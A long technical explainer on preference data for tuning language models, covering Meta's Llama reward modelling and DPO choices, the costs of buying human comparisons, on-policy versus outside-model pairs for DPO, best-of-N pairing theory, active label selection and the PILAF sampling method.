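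Meta removed the margin from the reward model's loss because it helped less as the data grew. This makes sense if the grades mainly substitute for missing data. With enough comparisons, a reward model can learn how much better one kind of response is than another from how consistently people choose it, without anyone grading the strength of the preference.

Meta still used the grades to choose which comparisons to train on. It trained both the reward model and the policy only on pairs marked "significantly better" or "better", and discarded pairs with the two weaker grades. Llama 2's small margins for the two remaining grades would have been 1 and 2/3, so the margin would have varied little between pairs.

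This filter was much stricter than Anthropic's, which removed only the weakest preferences. The Llama 2 results partly justify it, since the reward model predicted just 61% and 55% of choices in the two discarded grades. But Stiennon and colleagues had found that uncertain labels still improved OpenAI's reward model for summaries. Keeping only clear preferences also leaves fewer examples of the subtle differences between good responses. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports no test of the filter. If near-ties became more common, as they had for Llama 2, Meta discarded a growing share of the labels it paid for.

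A new step let labellers improve the response they had chosen, either by rewriting it themselves or by telling the model what to change. Some prompts therefore had three responses, with the edited one ranked first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. The reward model learned from all three.

Labellers can edit a response to add behaviour that sampling rarely produces, such as a clarifying question. But the edited text is then partly written by a human, and the reward model may learn to favour signs of human editing that are unrelated to quality. The paper does not separate the effect of edited responses from that of the other changes.

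Meta also replaced PPO with DPO, which needed less computing power for large models and gave better results, especially on following instructions. Meta trained the reward model on suitable comparisons from every round so far, but ran DPO mainly on the latest batches, whose responses were closest to the current policy's own. In each round, the reward model picked the best of 10 to 30 samples per prompt for supervised fine-tuning, which came before DPO.

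Meta added a term to the DPO loss, with a weight of 0.2, that rewards a higher probability for the chosen response. It did this to keep DPO from lowering the probability of the chosen response along with that of the rejected one.

### Buying comparisons week by week

Meta's papers contain little about the commercial side of collection, which Lambert describes from a buyer's point of view. Vendors of labelling can be hard to hire because they have limited capacity and prioritise large or influential customers. Some offer discounts on the first batches to attract buyers. Lambert reports that some vendors delivered the promised data only after customers threatened legal or financial action. Standard contracts often prohibit buyers from releasing what they make with the data.

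After signing a contract, the buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions that cover priorities and unusual cases. Vendors may book specialists in mathematics or programming weeks ahead, so a team whose model is late can't easily postpone the work.

In Lambert's example of a six-week, $500,000 contract, deliveries grow after the calibration weeks, and the buyer hopes to see the labels improve its model by the fourth or fifth week. For that, the buyer must already have working training and evaluation software. Without it, the buyer learns too late what the vendor should change, and the labels go stale as newer versions of the model replace the one that wrote the responses. An inexperienced buyer may spend the last weeks paying people to compare responses from a model it has little confidence in.

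Llama 2's batches grew in a similar way, from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last, as Meta added labellers and they became faster. The first seven batches contained only 20% of the total, so a buyer whose deliveries grow like this can discard much of the early data and still keep most of the comparisons.

At Lambert's prices of roughly one to ten dollars per label, $500,000 buys between 50,000 and 500,000 comparisons. A dataset the size of Llama 2's would cost between $1.4 million and $14 million, not counting the staff and computing needed to run the models. Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on preference data that never reaches a final model, and treats this as a normal cost. Buying human-written example responses is less rushed, because they don't depend on samples from a particular version of the model.

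### What developers disclose in 2026

In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert writes that leading labs still treat human preference data as a "competitive moat", even though academic studies find that AI-generated preferences perform comparably. He describes the workers who produce data for the most popular models as professionals. The public doesn't know how many of these workers there are, how often they agree or what share of the preferences comes from AI judges.

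Meta released the weights of Llama 2 and Llama 3 but not the human preference comparisons used to train them. It published the size of every batch for Llama 2, but gave the mix of subjects for Llama 3 only as percentages. The largest recent public releases of human preferences for training models come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer series, which also explores other uses of preference strength. OpenAI has published the labelling instructions for InstructGPT and, more recently, a Model Spec describing how its models should behave. But outsiders can't check how OpenAI turns the Model Spec into instructions for labellers, or whether the finished models match what labellers were told to prefer.

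## Direct Preference Optimization: pairs from the model being tuned or from other models

For Llama 3, Meta collected new comparisons before each round of DPO. Most developers who use DPO have no labellers, so they download a public preference dataset, and the responses in it usually come from models other than the one they are tuning. Several research groups have tested how much this matters, and their results seem to conflict.

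### The recipe and its first users

In the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues prescribe a basic protocol in which people choose between two samples from the reference model. For existing preference datasets, they use the SFT model that generated the responses, if it is available, as both the reference model and the starting policy. Otherwise, they fine-tune another model on the chosen responses alone and use that model for both.

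The paper's own experiments all depart from the recipe in some way.

| Task | Source of the responses | Source of the labels | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | GPT-2-large after SFT | Automatic sentiment classifier | The same GPT-2-large |
| Reddit summaries | Mostly OpenAI's summarisation models | OpenAI's labellers | GPT-J after SFT on human-written summaries |
| Dialogue | Anthropic's models | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Pythia 2.8B, fine-tuned on the chosen replies |

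Where the reference model wrote the responses, a classifier chose between them. Where people chose, other models had written the responses.

DPO still did well when it learned from other models' responses. GPT-4 preferred its Reddit summaries to the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. In direct comparisons, human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 also judged DPO's dialogue replies better than the chosen replies in Anthropic's test set. However, Rafailov and colleagues did not train a second policy on human choices between its own samples, so their results don't show how much better, if at all, DPO would have done with such pairs.

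### What the substitute reference model repairs

The DPO loss does not require the responses to come from the reference model. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, point out that the various tuning methods aim at the same best policy and would reach it with full coverage of the possible responses and unlimited computation. Real datasets cover only a tiny part of what a model could write, so the choice of responses affects the result.

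Suppose a developer wants to tune Pythia on Anthropic's chats. Untuned Pythia rarely produces replies like those in the dataset, so DPO would adjust the probabilities of the dataset's replies and change Pythia's usual replies only as a side effect. Fine-tuning Pythia on the chosen replies before DPO brings its output closer to the data.

The substitute model only partly fixes the problem, because it was trained only on the chosen responses, while the original model wrote both responses in each pair. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned their starting model on both chosen and rejected responses, which should bring it closer to the whole dataset.

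The substitute also begins with the chosen responses almost as probable as training can make them. Let $p(y)$ be the share of cases in which response $y$ is the chosen one for a prompt. The average log-probability of the chosen responses,

$$\sum_y p(y)\,\log \pi(y \mid x),$$

is highest when $\pi = p$. If fine-tuning reached that point exactly, any later change to the policy would lower the average. Tajwar and colleagues discuss this result and doubt that real fine-tuning gets there. They also saw chosen responses lose probability when the reference model did not meet this condition, so the substitute can't be the only cause.

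The reference model has another role, which Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, describe as adjusting the weight of each pair. The size of a pair's update is proportional to

$$\lambda = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

In ordinary DPO, every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. Pre-DPO changes this by running DPO once, making the tuned model the new reference, and then training the original model again on the same pairs. Pairs that the model learned well in the first run get more weight in the second.

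In the earlier moon example, the mistaken answer began 4 points ahead in log-probability. If a first run put the accurate answer 1 point ahead, the pair would start the second run with a weight of 0.62. If the first run instead widened the mistaken answer's lead to 6, the starting weight would be 0.45.

This raised scores by an average of 2.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.6 on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which an AI judge compares a model's responses with a baseline's. The experiments used public pairs from other models and also pairs from the tuned model, for which a reward model chose the best and worst of six samples. A reference model that differs from the starting policy is therefore not harmful in itself.

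### Probability that moves to responses nobody compared

PPO also depends on stored pairs, since its reward model was trained on them. But if the policy starts producing a new kind of bad response during PPO, the reward model still scores it, though perhaps wrongly. DPO draws no samples during training, so the probabilities of responses outside the stored pairs can change without affecting its loss.

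Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg, and the model can give only three answers. Answer A gives separate times for soft and hard eggs, B gives one vague range, and C discusses the history of eggs without giving a time. Outside models wrote A and B, and a labeller chose A over B. Nobody compared C with either. The true scores are 3 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C, and $\beta$ is 0.1.

| State of the policy | A, chosen | B, rejected | C, not compared | DPO loss | Average true score |
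|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 6% | 4% | 90% | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Outcome 1 | 15% | 1% | 84% | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Outcome 2 | 3% | 0.2% | 96.8% | 0.58 | 0.09 |

Before tuning, A is 1.5 times as probable as B. In both outcomes, A is 15 times as probable as B, so the loss is the same. But in outcome 2, the policy gives the useless answer more often than before tuning. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) says DPO has the advantage of not depending on how the samples were generated, but also notes that no theory guarantees how much a lower loss will raise the expected reward.

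If the model had written both responses itself, 97% of the pairs with two different answers would have included C, and labellers would usually have rejected it. If training on these pairs made A ten times more probable relative to both B and C, the only possible result would be A at 39%, B at 3% and C at 58%, because the three probabilities must add up to 1. The average score would be 1.22. As with the rare clarifying questions, much of the labelling would be wasted, because 81% of all pairs would contain C twice.

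If a model could adjust every response separately, DPO would produce something like outcome 1. But a language model uses the same parameters for all its responses, so lowering the probability of the rejected response can also lower that of a similar chosen one. In a small artificial problem, Tajwar and colleagues found that training on few prompts made the chosen responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely. As they added prompts, both could become less likely, and the lost probability went to responses outside the dataset.

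Tajwar and colleagues tuned a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on AlpacaFarm, a research collection of instructions and responses, using labels from a reward model. Both the chosen and the rejected responses became less probable. When they tuned the larger Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, which contains responses from many models labelled by GPT-4, the chosen responses became more probable. They suspect that the two responses in an UltraFeedback pair are easier to tell apart because they often come from models of different ability. Using responses from other models may therefore sometimes reduce the drop in the chosen responses' probability, though the two tests also differed in model size.

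Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, tries to add one missing response to the training. For each prompt, the reference model generates a response by always picking its most probable next token. If the policy still assigns a higher probability to the rejected response than to the chosen one, an extra penalty lowers the probability of this third response. In the egg example, the third response would usually be C.

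On AlpacaEval 2, the method raised Llama 3 8B's length-corrected win rate from 41.8% with ordinary DPO to 46.4%, and Gemma 2 9B's from 66.9% to 78.2%. Sun ranked the settings by their scores on this benchmark, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere. The method penalizes the third answer without anyone having judged it, and Sun acknowledges that some of these answers may be good and worth keeping.

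### Fresh samples against a fixed dataset

Experiments in 2024 tested the effect of drawing new samples from the policy throughout training. Human labelling would have been too slow and expensive, so the experiments used reward models or simple rules to choose between responses.

Tajwar and colleagues used response length as an artificial measure of quality so that they could check the true score throughout training. In one task, shorter was always better, so the reference model rarely wrote the best responses. In another, the best length was the dataset average of about 203 tokens, which the reference model already produced often. For on-policy DPO, the policy wrote several responses to each prompt, and a reward model ranked them to form new pairs. The reward model was trained on the same preference data as ordinary DPO.

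Fresh samples led to faster learning and a better final policy when short responses were best, but all the methods did about equally well when average-length responses were best. Fresh samples also helped in a harder version of the first task, in which the researchers truncated 95% of the dataset's responses so that the data looked unlike the reference model's output. So the advantage depended on how far the policy had to move from its initial behavior.

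Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a broader set of tests. They started from four public datasets of human choices: OpenAI's Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, and chats from Chatbot Arena. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on the human labels and used it to relabel every pair. From then on, they used the model's judgments in place of human ones, including in the final evaluation on 2,048 prompts.

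The researchers tuned models of 770 million parameters with IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes the gap between the two responses' shifts in log-probability towards a fixed target. They trained one version on the fixed dataset and the other, with the same loss, on the policy's latest samples, labelled by a smaller preference model that was itself trained on the fixed dataset. At equal KL divergence from the SFT model, the version with fresh samples generally won more comparisons, and its best result was higher on all four tasks. Its advantage was largest on summaries and helpfulness.

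They then tested whether fresh sampling did better simply because it covers more kinds of response. They saved all the pairs from a run with fresh samples, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them. On most tasks this did little better than the original dataset, but on Chatbot Arena it came much closer to fresh sampling. Replaying the pairs in their original order reproduces the first run, so for most tasks the order mattered. Each pair seems to help most when the policy still resembles the version that generated it. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, which suggests that slightly old samples are still useful.

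This effect may be specific to losses that push the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. When Tang and colleagues trained the policy only to imitate the chosen responses, the shuffled data worked about as well as fresh samples.

Another possibility was that the fixed datasets contained poor responses, so the researchers made new ones from policies at different stages of tuning. The 11-billion-parameter model labelled them all.

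| Source of the two responses | Result of training on the fixed dataset |
|---|---|
| Original dataset, on which the SFT model had trained | Hard to beat |
| SFT model and a policy after 800 steps | Similar overall, with the better of the two depending on the task |
| Policies after 800 and 4,000 steps | Worse |
| Policy after 4,000 steps, for both responses | Only slightly better than no preference tuning |

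The policy after 4,000 steps produced the best responses, but training a new policy on pairs of them improved it very little. Pairing its responses with those of a weaker policy to create a larger contrast did not help either. Pairs worked when they included at least one response that the SFT model was likely to produce.

The original dataset performed well, which supports the idea behind the substitute reference model. Other models and some people had written the dataset's responses, but the SFT model had trained on them, so Tang and colleagues treat them as roughly equivalent to the SFT model's own samples.

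Policies trained on the fixed data could tell its chosen responses from its rejected ones 60% to 70% of the time. Policies trained on fresh samples did so less than half the time but wrote better responses. A developer who judges DPO policies only by how well they separate the stored pairs could therefore pick the wrong one.

These models were small by 2024 standards. Larger policies, with up to 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap between fresh samples and the original dataset only slowly. The researchers could not say whether even larger policies would close it.

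### Pairing the model's own response with an outside one

Developers can also combine the two sources. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes generating one batch from the current model before training and mixing it with existing data from other models. This is cheaper than continuous sampling because it needs only one round of labelling.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, tested several mixtures on the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. For each prompt they collected four responses from the model itself and four from a pool of other open models. An AI judge, Llama 3.1 70B, scored each response from 0 to 9. The researchers formed four pairs per prompt, with the same distribution of score differences in every mixture, and ran ordinary DPO.

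Pairs with one response from the model being tuned and one from another model did best across the benchmarks, beating pairs of outside responses by 1.38 points and pairs of the model's own responses by 2.56. By subtraction, pairs of outside responses beat pairs of the model's own by 1.18 points, the opposite of what the rule "sample from the reference model" would predict.

A possible reason is that the outside responses were better. In another comparison, He and colleagues varied the level of the scores while keeping the distribution of score differences the same. Training on pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 beat training on pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less by 9.35 points. The pool included strong models, so outside pairs could have similar score differences but higher scores. The paper does not test this explanation directly.

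The researchers found that training on the mixture worked when each source supplied some of the chosen responses, but not when one source supplied all of them.

| Pairs used for DPO | Average over three benchmarks |
|---|---|
| One response from each source, either may win | 29.39 |
| Own response always chosen, outside response always rejected | 23.37 |
| Outside response always chosen, own response always rejected | 15.88 |

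The SFT model averages 16.87 on the same three benchmarks, so tuning on the last kind of pair made it slightly worse. He and colleagues suggest that the policy learned a shortcut. If every rejected response comes from one model, the policy can lower the loss by moving away from that model's style, regardless of each response's quality. When the policy itself wrote the rejected responses, training lowers the probability of nearly everything it normally writes.

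Score differences may also have contributed, because the one-sided sets paired high-scoring responses with low-scoring ones. In a separate test, models trained on pairs with large score differences did worse than models trained on pairs with moderate ones. Even so, the collapse in the last row is a reason to avoid treating a much stronger model's responses as winners over the policy's own.

A multilingual experiment supports sampling from the model being tuned. *CroCo* (2026) tuned EuroLLM, a 9-billion-parameter model, on pairs from its own responses, then repeated the procedure with responses from the smaller aya-3B, keeping everything else the same. Training on EuroLLM's own responses led to gains in 10 of 14 settings. With aya-3B's responses, the gains were at most 1.7 points and were often zero or slightly negative.

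*CroCo* attributes the difference to the source of the responses, not their quality. But aya-3B has a third as many parameters as EuroLLM, so this comparison alone can't rule out a difference in quality. DPO on the outside pairs still did better than supervised fine-tuning on outside responses and did not make the model forget earlier skills.

The order of training may also matter. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) studies schedules that switch between a model's own pairs, labelled by the reward model PairRM, and pairs from elsewhere. The paper notes that researchers seldom train on the model's own pairs first and outside pairs last. That order brings back the mismatch between the data and the policy at the end of training.

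### Learning from two weaker models

The strongest evidence that on-policy data is unnecessary comes from pairs in which neither response is especially good. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses, even when both come from weaker models. The difference indicates how to improve, and the tuned model may be able to keep improving in that direction beyond the quality of the better response.

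The researchers used DPO to tune the same Tülu 3 8B model that He and colleagues used. A small outside model, such as Qwen 2.5 3B, supplied the chosen responses, so the source of a response replaced a human label. They compared the result with the official DPO version of Tülu 3, whose developers had used much stronger models to produce better chosen responses. The model trained with the small model's chosen responses scored 0.4 points higher on average.

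Tuning Tülu on pairs whose chosen responses came from Llama 3.2 3B raised its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 5.5 points, even though that model does worse than Tülu on these problems. The gain therefore probably did not come from imitating Llama's answers.

The Allen Institute used this approach for Olmo 3, a later family of open models, with a stronger outside model supplying the chosen responses and a weaker one the rejected responses. The same model's response is therefore always preferred, as in the one-sided pairs that damaged Tülu 3. The effect probably differs because the policy's own responses are not the rejected ones. If the policy learns to recognise which model wrote a response, it learns to prefer the stronger model's style to the weaker one's, which may well be an improvement.

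### Can the results be reconciled?

Much of the conflict arises because the experiments compared different things. Tajwar et al. and Tang et al. found that fresh samples throughout training worked better than a fixed dataset, while He et al. compared fixed datasets with one another. Pairs from other models can work better than a fixed set of the model's own samples and still work worse than fresh samples drawn from the policy throughout training.

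The result for weak pairs has a similar limit. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* compares them with Tülu 3's official data, which also drew heavily on outside models. The comparison shows that strong outside models were not necessary, but leaves open whether pairs from weak models are as good as fresh samples from the policy.

"Off-policy" responses also vary widely in how far they are from the policy. A response from another company's chat model may be one that the policy could easily have written, since many such models have learned from similar text. In the experiments by Tang and colleagues, the policy had moved far from the SFT model after 4,000 steps. The probability that the reference model gives a response is therefore more informative than the name of the model that wrote it. Tajwar and colleagues propose averaging this probability over a dataset to measure how well the data covers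 the reference model's output. Reporting this average for every dataset would make the experiments easier to compare.

Tang and colleagues found that a larger contrast between two distant responses didn't help, but the contrast between two weak models was enough to improve Tülu 3. The first experiment compared small models at equal KL divergence, and the second judged a larger model by benchmark scores. Either difference could explain the disagreement, but no experiment has varied them one at a time.

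It is also unclear how far these results apply to human choices. The controlled comparisons relied on reward models, AI judges, length rules or the source of the response, and none reports collecting new human labels for each source. The closest human evidence comes from the GPT-2 and Anthropic experiments with updated samples, which trained separate reward models and used PPO.

Human labellers would probably change the balance between the sources. OpenAI's labellers often disagreed about two samples from the same tuned model, and replacing one sample with another model's response should often make the choice easier. The same dataset can then be used to tune several models. But if the outside model wins 90% of the comparisons, 90% of the pairs have the form that damaged Tülu 3. A team that collects mixed pairs should count how often each source wins before training on them.

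## Choosing which samples to compare

A model can easily generate dozens of responses to a prompt, but a labeller can read only a few. In the basic protocol, the labeller sees two chosen at random. A team can instead pick the extremes of a larger set, look for the pairs that should improve the reward model most, or change how the model samples. Most tests of these methods used an automatic scorer instead of human labellers. Some tests measured only the reward model's accuracy and others measured the tuned model, but a method that improves one doesn't always improve the other.

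### What a reward model learns from the best of N

In best-of-N pairing, the model writes N responses and a judge picks the best, which becomes the chosen response. The rejected response can be a random one of the others (best against random) or the one the judge considers worst (best against worst). With N = 2, both variants are the same as the basic protocol.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what scores a reward model learns from such pairs. They assume that every response has a true score and that the judge never makes a mistake. The exact answer is simplest when the rejected response is a fresh, independent sample from the same model and not one of the original N. The learned reward is then

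$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{P_{\text{best-of-}N}(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} + c(x) \approx (N-1)\log F(x,y) + \text{constant},$$

where $F$ is the share of the model's responses that are no better than $y$. The approximation holds when no single response takes up much of the probability. It follows because the best of N is no better than $y$ only if all N responses are no better, which has probability $F^N$.

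The learned gap between a response at the 90th percentile and one at the 50th is $(N-1)\log(0.9/0.5)$, which is 0.59 at $N = 2$ and 4.1 at $N = 8$. Under Bradley-Terry, those gaps correspond to choosing the better response 64% and 98% of the time. Even with a perfect judge, the figures are below 100% because nobody compares the fresh sample with the winner, and the fresh sample is the better of the two in one pair out of $N + 1$.

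If the rejected response is instead the worst of a second, independent set of N samples, the learned gap becomes $(N-1)$ times the difference in $\log(F/(1-F))$.

| Percentiles of the two responses | Fresh sample rejected, N = 2 | Fresh sample rejected, N = 8 | Worst of a fresh set rejected, N = 2 | Worst of a fresh set rejected, N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50th and 10th | 1.6 | 11.3 | 2.2 | 15.4 |
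| 90th and 50th | 0.59 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 15.4 |
| 99th and 90th | 0.10 | 0.67 | 2.4 | 16.8 |

Both versions rank all responses correctly, but the size of the reward gaps depends on N and the percentiles, not on how much better one response is than another. With a fresh sample as the rejected response, the reward model learns large gaps among poor responses and small gaps among good ones, where a tuned policy will need the most guidance.

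The choice of N also changes how far tuning moves the policy. Going from N = 2 to N = 8 multiplies every gap by seven, which is equivalent to dividing $\beta$ by seven unless the team rescales the scores. If $\beta$ is 1 and the samples come from the reference model, the best policy for the first version is exactly the best-of-N distribution.

In practice the rejected response usually comes from the same set as the winner, so the winner is better in every pair. The loss then has no finite minimum, because the reward model can always lower it by widening the gaps between scores. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, if the scores are bounded, the learned gaps approach those of the independent versions as N grows.

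### Wider gaps but fewer comparisons in the middle

A ranking is easier to learn when the responses' scores are far apart. An error of 1 point in the reward model's estimate of the gap may reverse the order of two responses that should be 0.59 points apart, but not of two that should be 4.1 points apart.

However, a larger N also removes most comparisons between middling responses. Suppose a team collects 10,000 pairs. With N = 2, about 2,500 of them have both responses between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the model's response quality. With N = 8, there are about 620 such pairs if the best response is paired with a random one, and only 39 if it is paired with the worst. The reward model must then infer the order of middling responses mostly from comparisons with very good and very bad ones.

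Pukdee and colleagues call the measure of this problem the connectivity degree:

$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g}\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{training pairs}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{test pairs}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}.$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are two possible reward functions, and $\Delta f$ is the gap that $f$ puts between the two responses in a pair. If $\lambda$ is small, $f$ and $g$ can nearly agree on all the training pairs and still disagree about the pairs that matter later. The gaps grow in proportion to N, but the bounds on $\lambda$ contain terms that shrink exponentially.

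The paper recommends a large N when preference labels are scarce, and a small N with more prompts when labels are cheap, as they are with an AI judge.

Results from a synthetic test matched this advice. Larger N gave better accuracy with few pairs, but from 8,192 pairs on, N = 2 did at least as well as any larger value. At 131,072 pairs, N = 2 was up to 10 points more accurate than N = 8.

The researchers then used real prompts from UltraFeedback, responses from Llama 3.1 8B and an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, as the judge. Larger N again helped when there were few pairs. The difference disappeared with more pairs, but N = 2 never did better than the larger values. Pairing the best response with the worst beat pairing the best with a random one on small datasets and matched it on large ones. All these results are for reward-model accuracy, as the researchers didn't tune a policy.

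The advice for scarce labels is much weaker when people do the judging. In the UltraFeedback test, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. The smaller dataset has a quarter as many pairs, but a labeller would have to read 32,768 responses to find its winners, compared with 16,384 for the larger one. Pukdee and colleagues suggest a knockout tournament and say that it takes at most $\log_2 N$ comparisons, rounded up, but that is the number of rounds. A knockout among 16 responses has four rounds and 15 comparisons, so the smaller dataset would need 30,720 human comparisons and the larger one 8,192.

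A large N makes more sense where people can pick the best sample at a glance, as they often can with images. It also makes sense if a reward model narrows the set first and a person judges only the final pair, as in Anthropic's best-of-16 comparisons. But then errors in that reward model affect which samples people see.

The same theory suggests changing which responses enter the set. The learned gap between two responses grows with the share of the model's output that falls between them. Suppose a harmful response is at the 10th percentile and an acceptable one is at the 50th. With N = 4 and a fresh sample as the rejected response, the gap is 4.8. If the team replaces some of the better responses with mediocre ones, so that the acceptable response moves to the 70th percentile and the harmful one stays at the 10th, the gap rises to 5.8.

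Pukdee and colleagues tested this by making responses in some score ranges more or less common. On a safety dataset, increasing the share of low-scoring responses improved the reward model and increasing the share of high-scoring ones hurt it substantially, as predicted. On school mathematics problems, accuracy rose when they removed responses with middling scores. They explain that the model's responses were already strong, so its middling responses scored about as well as the correct answers in the test set. This fits the theory, but to predict the result, a team would have needed to know the scores of both the model's responses and the correct test answers.

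### Spending labels on unsettled pairs

Active selection chooses which pairs from an unlabelled pool to send to labellers. It trains a reward model on the labels collected so far, uses that model to pick the next pairs, and repeats.

Many methods choose the pairs for which the reward model's predictions are most uncertain. D-optimal design, a standard method from statistics, picks the pairs that most reduce the overall uncertainty in the reward model's parameters. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that this wastes labels. Ranking two responses only requires determining which has the higher score, and that can be clear even when the size of the gap is very uncertain.

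Their greedy rule picks the pair with the largest value of

$$\text{margin of error} - |\text{estimated gap}|.$$

This is how much the margin of error must shrink before the likely range of the gap excludes zero. The invented figures below show how the rules differ.

| Pair | Estimated gap | Margin of error | Likely range | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | −1.0 |
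| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.6 to 1.0 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 to 0.4 | 0.2 |

A rule based only on the margin of error picks pair A, although that pair's order is already clear. Uncertainty sampling, another common method, picks pair C because it has the smallest estimated gap. Zhao and Jun's rule picks pair B.

The greedy rule's advantage is greatest when a few pairs are much closer than the rest. Suppose there are $d$ unrelated pairs, with one small gap of $\epsilon$ and all other gaps equal to 1. A rule based only on the margin of error spreads its labels almost evenly and needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ of them, while the greedy rule needs about $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and a smallest gap of 0.1, the totals are roughly 10,000 and 200 labels, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

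Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, whose labels are real human choices. They used Gemma 2, a small open model, to turn each response into a list of numbers. They left Gemma 2 unchanged and trained only a final scoring layer. They requested labels in batches of 50 and averaged the results over 50 runs.

The greedy rule predicted held-out choices more accurately than random selection, D-optimal design and three other methods. D-optimal design did well at first and then improved slowly. Zhao and Jun attribute this to the fact that it didn't use the labels already collected. Uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up.

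Each reward model also picked the best of eight responses to 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models judged the picks and favoured those made with the greedy rule. The advantage over D-optimal design was small, and some of the error ranges included zero. This shows that the reward model can select better responses, but nobody tuned a policy against it.

The theory also assumes one correct order for every pair. If people disagree about a pair because they want different things, more labels will measure the disagreement but won't resolve it. Finding responses that bring out differences in values requires another kind of sampling.

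*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests how active selection affects the tuned model, using DPO with fresh samples from the current policy. The method first selects prompts or responses the policy is uncertain about, then filters pairs by the gap in their reward scores. The paper finds that random selection with the same number of labels is hard to beat. Its plausible explanation is that when a strong model has just written all the candidates, even a random pair is relevant to the policy's behaviour, so a selection rule has less to improve.

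Asghari and colleagues are far more optimistic about guided exploration. Extrapolating from the tenfold saving they measured, they expect their algorithm to achieve with one million labels what single-round training would achieve with one billion.

### PILAF: sampling around the current policy

*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) changes how the model generates responses, whereas the methods described so far choose among existing ones. It applies when a team collects new labels partway through tuning, and its direct goal is a better policy.

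Feng and colleagues start with the usual tuning objective, reward minus the KL penalty, but use people's true scores in place of a reward model's. They call this objective $J$.

DPO trains only on choices. If $\Delta^*$ is the true score gap between two responses and $\Delta_\theta$ is the gap implied by the current policy's shifts in log-probability, then a step that improves $J$ corrects each pair in proportion to $\Delta^* - \Delta_\theta$. The DPO update instead uses the difference in probabilities, $\sigma(\Delta^*) - \sigma(\Delta_\theta)$, which is about $\sigma'(\Delta_\theta)(\Delta^* - \Delta_\theta)$ when the two gaps are close.

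The extra factor $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic function, which is 0.25 when the implied gap is zero and 0.045 when the gap is 3. For an error of the same size, DPO therefore corrects a policy that already favours one response this strongly less than a fifth as much as a policy that favours neither.

PILAF compensates by sampling such pairs more often. It needs to divide the usual probability of each pair by $\sigma'$, and

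$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(\Delta)} = 2 + e^{\Delta} + e^{-\Delta}.$$

The constant 2 corresponds to ordinary pairs from the policy. The two exponentials correspond to pairs with one response from a distribution $\pi^+$, which gives extra weight to responses that tuning has made more probable, and one from $\pi^-$, which gives them less.

1. Half of the time, draw both responses from the current policy.
2. The other half of the time, draw one response from $\pi^+$ and one from $\pi^-$.

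To write a response, the program combines the scores $h$ that the policy and the reference model give to every possible next token, before it converts them to probabilities:

$$\pi^+:\; (1+\beta)\,h_\theta - \beta\,h_{\mathrm{ref}}, \qquad \pi^-:\; (1-\beta)\,h_\theta + \beta\,h_{\mathrm{ref}}.$$

So $\pi^-$ lies between the policy and the reference model, and $\pi^+$ goes further than the policy in the direction that tuning has moved it. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to begin with "Sure" or "No", and the policy is three times as likely to begin with "Sure" as with "No". With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio is 3.3 to 1 for $\pi^+$ and 2.7 to 1 for $\pi^-$. The difference at each token is small but adds up over a long response.

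PILAF needs no more labels per pair than ordinary sampling, but it takes 1.5 times as much computation to generate the responses. It has no effect in the first round, when the policy and the reference model are identical.

Feng and colleagues tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Anthropic's prompts. A Skywork reward model simulated the labellers' choices and scored the final policies. In the batched test, the reward model labelled new responses to all the prompts before a second round of training. In the continuous test, it labelled new pairs at every step.

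| How the two responses were drawn | Batched: reward | Batched: KL | Batched: $J$ | Continuous: reward | Continuous: KL | Continuous: $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the policy | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 | −4.96 | 21.50 | −7.11 |
| Best and worst of 8, by the policy's implied score | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 | −5.54 | 12.35 | −6.77 |
| One from the policy, one from the reference model | −10.51 | 22.86 | −12.80 | −6.42 | 16.46 | −8.07 |
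| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 | −4.88 | 15.42 | −6.42 |

(The paper prints −8.96 for the third method's last value, but its reward and KL divergence give −8.07.)

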